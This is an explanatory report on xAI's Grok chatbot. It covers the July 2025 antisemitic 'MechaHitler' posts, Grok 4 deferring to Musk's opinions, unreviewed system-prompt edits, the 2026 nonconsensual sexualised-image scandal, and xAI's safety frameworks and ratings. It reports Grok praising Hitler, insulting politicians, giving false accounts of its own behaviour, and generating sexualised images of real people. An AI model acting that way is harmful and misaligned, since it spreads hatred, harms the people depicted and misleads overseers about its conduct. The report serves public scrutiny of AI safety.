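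The explanations are compatible, and the most likely account combines them. The model had learned antisemitic material in training and had only a weak tendency to refuse to use it. The weekend's prompt changes pushed it towards provocation, the restored instructions made it mirror whatever it read, and hostile users took advantage. The software developer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quoted, argued that a prompt tweak could not push other companies' models into Nazism. That is probably too sweeping, because determined users have coaxed hateful text out of other chatbots. But he is right that the prompt was only part of the cause, since a model with stronger safeguards should have been able to follow an instruction to be blunt without praising Hitler.

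Tech Policy Press went further and called Grok's behaviour "engineered, not emergent". xAI deliberately made Grok more provocative and more suspicious of journalists, but nothing shows that anyone there wanted it to endorse Hitler, and the company's hurry to delete the posts suggests that nobody did.

### Grok 4 and the name "Hitler"

Within days, Grok 4 also answered "Jews" when asked to say in one word who was mainly responsible for mass migration to the West, The Intercept reported. On 13 July, a user showed that Grok 4 Heavy, the $300-a-month version, gave its surname as "Hitler", according to Tech Edition's *Grok chatbot now barred from referencing Elon Musk or calling itself Hitler* (2025).

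xAI explained on 15 July that Grok has no surname, so the model had searched the internet for one and found the "MechaHitler" meme. The earlier scandal had thus become source material for the next model. xAI added an instruction that Grok should not trust outside sources about its own identity and should avoid searching for them.

Users had also noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. xAI said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said. xAI changed the prompt to instruct Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A note in the prompt said a fix to the underlying model was "in the works", so xAI evidently did not expect the new wording to be enough.

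### What a chatbot's account of itself can prove

On 8 July, Grok was also posting obscene insults about Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk. Bibliographic records list a Guardian article from that day by Jakub Krupa, with a headline that described Grok's answers about Polish politics as "expletive-laden rants". The newspaper questioned Grok directly, and later accounts of the article quote the chatbot as replying that "truth takes priority over politeness" and that it would plead guilty to being rude if telling an "inconvenient truth about Tusk" required it.

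Polskie Radio, Poland's public radio broadcaster, lists The Guardian among its sources for a similar story, *Musk pulls hateful X posts after AI chatbot lauds Hitler* (2025). It describes an exchange in which Grok denied being biased and said it answered as it did because xAI had made it a truth seeker. When a user asked in neutral terms, however, Grok dismissed the claim that Tusk was a traitor as a right-wing media narrative. This difference makes it hard to treat either answer as a settled opinion.

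Grok gave many such accounts of itself that week. It called the "MechaHitler" name "pure satire" and blamed its offensive posts on "an earlier model iteration", which does not match xAI's later explanation. When a user asked why some posts had vanished, it suggested that "higher-ups at xAI" had intervened, according to Information Age. It later denied that the incident had happened. CNN's *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot is suddenly posting antisemitic tropes* reported that Grok also told a reporter it drew on 4chan. That answer is weak evidence for Riedl's suspicion about the training data, because a model has no list of its training documents to consult and may have generated a likely-sounding answer to a leading question.

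In *‘Garbage in, garbage out’ behind AI’s Nazi meltdown*, Tufekci aptly calls language models "plausibility engines". A model generates text that fits the conversation, so its explanations can be plausible but false. Grok had no more access to xAI's reasons for deleting posts than its users did. Musk made much the same point in August 2025, after X briefly suspended the @grok account and Grok told users the reason was its remarks on Gaza. "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended," he wrote.

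A chatbot is more reliable when it reports text in its input, such as its system prompt, because it can copy that text. If many users get the same wording in separate conversations, the wording is probably genuine. In February 2025, Grok's output revealed a system prompt instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, confirmed that an employee had added it.

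Evidence about Grok's system prompt can be unreliable. In July 2025 a user asked Grok 4 Heavy whether it had instructions to hide its system prompt, and it answered yes. Willison reported this as a loss of transparency, then added that the cause might be a display fault. When another user extracted a prompt, Willison warned that Grok might have found a different version's prompt by searching the web.

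The Guardian's exchange with Grok shows that the chatbot defended its insults when the newspaper asked about them, but it is weak evidence of what caused the behaviour. The reply sounds a lot like the retired instruction to "tell it like it is", and the article appeared on the day that instruction was active. This supports xAI's account a little, but the published line about political incorrectness could have produced the same kind of reply.

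xAI uses the @grok account for its own announcements as well as the chatbot's replies, so the apology could have been either. Ha judged that it appeared to be an official company statement and not generated text. If so, it came from people who could inspect the code but also had a reputation to protect. The Guardian covered the apology on 12 July in Maya Yang's article "Elon Musk's AI firm apologizes after chatbot Grok praises Hitler". Soon afterwards Grok told users that "deprecated code" had made it echo extremist posts. This reply adds no evidence, because by then Grok could have picked up the explanation from xAI's own posts.

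### Reactions from officials and the Anti-Defamation League

The Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that fights antisemitism, called the posts "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic" and warned that they would encourage hatred already growing on X. It urged all developers of language models to avoid producing such content, according to *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal* (Burke, 2025). In January, the League had defended Musk, unlike many other Jewish organisations, when people compared his gesture at an inauguration event to a Nazi salute.

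Krzysztof Gawkowski, Poland's deputy prime minister and digital affairs minister, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital chief. He asked the European Commission to investigate whether Grok was breaching the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (Tar, 2025, *X's Grok chatbot faces call from Poland for EU probe*). He cited risks to fundamental rights as well as the offensive posts.

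Turkey acted faster, after Grok insulted President Erdoğan, his late mother and the country's founder, Atatürk. A court ordered Grok blocked, which the BBC's *Musk's AI firm deletes posts after chatbot praises Hitler* (2025) described as Turkey's first ban on access to an AI tool. Reuters' *Poland to report Musk's chatbot Grok to EU for offensive comments* (2025) says the order covered only some content. Ankara's chief prosecutor opened an investigation. Officials in both Poland and Turkey were responding mainly to insults against their own leaders, not to Grok's praise of Hitler.

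After the posts, the General Services Administration, which buys technology for the federal government, dropped a planned deal to give its staff access to Grok. Members of Congress sent xAI a letter of inquiry, which 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler* lists among its sources. But within a week of the posts, the Defense Department had awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, alongside contracts for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The General Services Administration later reversed its decision, and federal agencies can now use Grok for unclassified work until March 2027 for 42 cents.

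## What Grok's failures show about safety practices at xAI

xAI blamed Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025 on a software update that revived retired instructions. It had already had to explain two other changes to Grok's instructions that year. The sexualised images that Grok produced from December were a different kind of failure, because the product was mostly doing what its users asked. By then xAI had signed international safety commitments and published a safety framework, which is a company's statement of which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

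### Two unapproved changes to the prompt

In February 2025, an xAI employee instructed Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, the co-founder who led xAI's engineering, said the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI removed the instruction once users pointed it out. Babuschkin said that Musk had no part in the change and that "the system is working as it should".

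His defence has some merit, since outsiders could read the instruction and xAI reversed it quickly. But nobody caught it until it had gone live. One employee had changed Grok's answers for everyone, on a subject in which the company's owner had a personal interest, without needing anyone else's approval. The employee's previous job is irrelevant, because a review step is most useful for catching mistakes by people who don't yet know the rules.

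Three months later, Guardian staff were among those who questioned Grok about its unprompted remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa. Edser's *SpaceX has listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk* quotes xAI as blaming "an unauthorised modification" that had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Any safeguards xAI had added since February had not prevented a second unapproved edit.

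xAI has published its system prompts since that incident. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), only Anthropic and xAI had released any. But published prompts help outsiders only if they are complete, and xAI's were incomplete in July.

### Sexualised images of real people

xAI added image editing to Grok in March 2025. By May the news site 404 Media was reporting that Grok would digitally undress women in public replies on X. The practice became a craze in late December, when users had Grok alter photographs of women and girls, without their consent, to show them in revealing clothing or sexual poses. The @grok account posted many of the results where anyone could see them.

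Reuters counted 102 attempts to use Grok to put women in bikinis during ten minutes on 2 January 2026, or about 600 an hour. Bloomberg reported an analysis of the 24 hours from 5 to 6 January that found 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour. The second figure is probably higher because it covered more kinds of image and followed several days of publicity. In another sample of 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January, about 2 per cent appeared to show people aged 18 or younger. Thirty of the 20,000 images showed "young or very young" women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes.

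Musk said on 14 January that he was aware of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok. The sample of 20,000 doesn't contradict him, because swimwear is not nudity. His remark is harder to reconcile with a finding by the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics that Wired had published a week earlier. The group had examined about 800 items recovered from Grok's website and app, and almost a tenth appeared to show very young people in sexual situations.

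xAI restricted the feature in stages. On 9 January it limited the @grok account's image replies to paying subscribers, but other users could still make such images elsewhere on X and in the Grok app. On 14 January it announced that X users could no longer have Grok put real people in revealing clothing. CBS News found on 26 January that Grok still allowed it. In March xAI restricted image generation on its own website and app to subscribers, and in June Wired reported that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women.

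The delay is more damaging to xAI than the original lapse. The company removed the February instruction as soon as users complained, so it could act fast when it wanted to, yet the first reports of undressed images came seven months before the craze. xAI may have delayed because it saw the stray instruction as a fault and the loosely restricted image tool as a selling point. When SpaceX later sold shares to the public, it listed Grok's "spicy" mode as a risk for investors.

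X put the responsibility on users. A spokesperson said anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Users did choose to make these images, and many must have known the subjects would object. But the comparison with uploading leaves out xAI's part. Unlike a platform that hosts an upload, xAI's software made the images as well as publishing them.

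Governments reacted within days. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia on 11 January and the Philippines on 16 January. The Philippines lifted its block on 21 January after xAI agreed to remove certain tools. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January after X said it had added safeguards, and Indonesia restored access on 1 February. The blocks were short, but they seem to have led to concessions that months of press reports had not.

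Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into Grok images on 12 January, and California's attorney general followed two days later. The European Union announced its own later that month, and 35 state attorneys general called on xAI to stop the images. In February, data protection authorities in Britain and Ireland began inquiries, and French police searched X's Paris offices in a wider case that also covers Holocaust denial. Prosecutors summoned Musk to a hearing on 20 April, but he did not attend. Irish police had 244 investigations into Grok images by early March, about half of them involving suspected child abuse material. On 11 June, Canada's privacy commissioner found that Grok had broken Canadian privacy law.

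Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on 15 January over sexualised images that users had made of her, some of them from a photograph of her as a child. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued in California in March, and the city of Baltimore brought a consumer protection case the same month. In June the British MP Jess Asato sued for misuse of private information. Some of the plaintiffs argue that xAI is liable for its product's design, as a manufacturer would be. If courts accept this argument, it would matter much less that a user typed the request.

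Bibliographic records list at least seven Guardian articles on the scandal between 2 and 16 January. The headline of Nick Robins-Early's article of 2 January included the phrase "minors in minimal clothing". Reuters attributed similar words to Grok, so the phrase is weak evidence of what went wrong at xAI. On 5 January Helena Horton reported that St. Clair was "horrified" by the images, ten days before St. Clair sued. Jason Wilson's article of 8 January cited data on the number of images, and on 11 January Amelia Gentleman and Helena Horton described how the tool "went viral". The Future of Life Institute's index also cites The Guardian, but for a different company's failures, in Johana Bhuiyan's August 2025 article about Adam Raine, a ChatGPT user whose family blames OpenAI for his suicide.

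### xAI's safety frameworks and model cards

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and fifteen other companies agreed to publish safety frameworks and to be open about their models' risks. xAI (2025) released a first draft on 10 February that covered only "future models not currently in development". The company promised an update within three months but took six to publish the final version.

Grok 4 came out in between, on 9 July 2025, without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, limits and safeguards. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless" (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible" and said "it's not about competition" (Al-Sibai, *Ring The Alarm*). Both men worked for rivals, and Musk was suing OpenAI at the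 time, but anyone could check that no card existed. Google and OpenAI had also released models before their cards were ready, so xAI was unusual mainly in giving no sign that one was coming.

Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI published a model card for Grok 4 and its finished framework on 20 August, six weeks after the launch.

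In that framework, xAI (2025) set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. For misuse, the model had to answer fewer than one in twenty of a private set of biology and chemistry questions that xAI wants its models to refuse. For loss of control, it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

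This second limit is remarkably loose for a company that Musk founded to build a "maximum truth-seeking AI". MASK is also an odd measure of the danger. AI Lab Watch objected in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", meaning an AI that pursues harmful aims of its own. A model could score well on it and still hide a plan that nobody thought to ask about. The objection goes slightly too far, because supervisors need honest answers from a system they are trying to control, but a pass mark of one half gives them little assurance of getting those answers.

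xAI failed to keep even to these limits. On 28 August, eight days after publishing the framework, it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that broke the policy's terms, according to Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. The honesty limit seems to have been the problem. The LessWrong version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* suggests that xAI considered coding tools outside its scope, although the framework made no such exception. An exception would be hard to justify in any case. In xAI's own account, many scenarios for losing control of an AI depend on its skill at hacking, and a coding model is more likely to have that skill than a chatbot.

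xAI (2025) revised the framework on 30 December, to comply with a new California law, and kept both limits. The image craze was already under way. The revised text repeated a claim from August that having Grok answer the public on X was an "accelerant" for finding and fixing risks, because xAI monitored the replies and responded rapidly. The following weeks were a fair test of that claim, and xAI did badly. Sexualised images did not fall under either of the framework's main headings. However, in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published that November, the company had described input filters meant to reject requests for child sexual abuse material. Either those filters did not cover the image tool or they did not work well enough.

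The current framework, which xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June, is better in some respects. It covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. xAI now promises a full risk assessment at least once a year, and says it will release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. But it has dropped both numerical limits, and outsiders cannot easily tell which risks xAI would consider unacceptable. The California law requires large AI companies to follow their own safety policies, which gives all of them a reason to write policies that are hard to break. There is no direct evidence that this was xAI's motive.

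xAI has begun publishing its model cards sooner and making them more detailed. The Grok 4.1 card appeared on the day the model was released. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports tests for weapons knowledge, hacking and manipulation. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, and xAI published the model's card six days later. xAI released its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) with the model on 12 August, but had to correct several results within a week, including those on self-harm and honesty.

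xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) includes a child-safety test in which the model complied with none of the prompts. This is reassuring about text, but it does not show whether the image generator behind the January scandal is safe. Grok 4.5 can read images, but the card's tests do not cover generating them.

### Outside ratings

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, gave xAI an F in July 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. xAI scored 0.65 out of 4.3 and fell from fourth place to seventh, ahead of only DeepSeek and Mistral.

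| Area | xAI's grade | Best grade |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D- | C+ |
| Current harms | F | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D | B- |
| Existential safety | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | B+ |

Reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing and no sign of a substantial safety team. They said the framework had "some useful threat modeling", but judged its limits "effectively non-binding" because it named nobody with the authority to stop a release. The release of Grok Code Fast 1 supports that judgment.

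The image scandal accounts for part of the fall. The institute had added an indicator for major safety incidents since its previous edition, and reviewers cited the images when they failed xAI on current harms. If xAI had earned a C- in that area, as the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba did, its overall score would have been about 0.9, the same as theirs. That would still have been a very poor grade, so the scandal explains xAI's rank better than it explains the low score.

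The ratings are limited because the institute relies mostly on what companies disclose. xAI did not return its survey, so some of the low marks may reflect secrecy more than neglect. The panel included Stuart Russell, who was Musk's expert witness against OpenAI that spring. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, but his involvement makes it harder to dismiss the result as the work of Musk's opponents. The evidence also predates the June framework and the Grok 4.5 card. Reviewers had complained that xAI published no data on whether its models could speed up AI research, and the new card includes a test of this. But xAI presents a high score on the test as a strength and doesn't discuss the danger of an AI that helps build its successors.

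xAI's rivals did not do well either. The best overall grade was a C+, and reviewers accused the leading companies of weakening earlier promises to pause development. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing, and leave it unclear who has the final say. By December 2025 only twelve companies had published a framework at all, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and xAI was one of them. So xAI has many of the industry's common weaknesses, in a more severe form than the leading labs.

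### How far do the scandals bear on catastrophic risk?

The California law that xAI cites defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Nothing Grok has done comes close to this. The images seriously harmed the people in them, but safety frameworks are not designed to prevent that kind of harm.

There are good reasons not to infer much about xAI's precautions against severe dangers from Grok's public failures. A company may deliberately tolerate crude or offensive output and still be strict about pathogens. xAI offered an "Unhinged Mode" that it advertised as objectionable, and it uses separate filters for questions about biological and chemical weapons. The image scandal is particularly weak evidence about loss of control, since Grok was following users' instructions. A company's record of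 public harm is also an unreliable guide to its other precautions. OpenAI and Google both face lawsuits over deaths that families attribute to chatbots, yet they test for severe dangers far more thoroughly than xAI does.

The prompt incidents are more relevant, because xAI counts the system prompt among its safeguards against helping with weapons. If an employee could insert a line to protect Musk's reputation without review, an employee could presumably also have deleted a line about nerve agents. Filters and training would still have been in place, so the deletion alone would not have been enough to cause a disaster. But it would have removed one safeguard, and outsiders would have been less likely to notice it than the line about Musk, since few people ask Grok about nerve agents in public.

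xAI's quick fixes are only partly reassuring. Journalists and ordinary users spotted most of Grok's failures because they happened publicly on X, but someone who wanted help with a pathogen would ask in a private chat. xAI acknowledged in both of its 2025 frameworks that private use makes reports from outsiders less useful, so it would have to find the gravest misuse itself. It has a poor record of finding problems itself, and in January 2026 it was slow to act even on publicly visible harm.

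Recent direct tests of whether Grok would help to make a weapon gave better results than the scandals would suggest. With its safeguards on, Grok 4.5 failed to refuse 2.1 per cent of dangerous biology questions and 3.3 per cent of chemistry ones. Both figures would have met the old limit of one in twenty, though xAI may have used different questions. When testers deliberately tried to get round the safeguards, the model complied with 0.73 per cent of the requests it should have refused. The safeguards have to withhold a lot of knowledge, because without them the model answered 65.5 per cent of questions correctly on a test of practical virology. xAI describes this knowledge as "sub-threshold" but does not give the threshold. It also ran the refusal tests itself, on its own questions.
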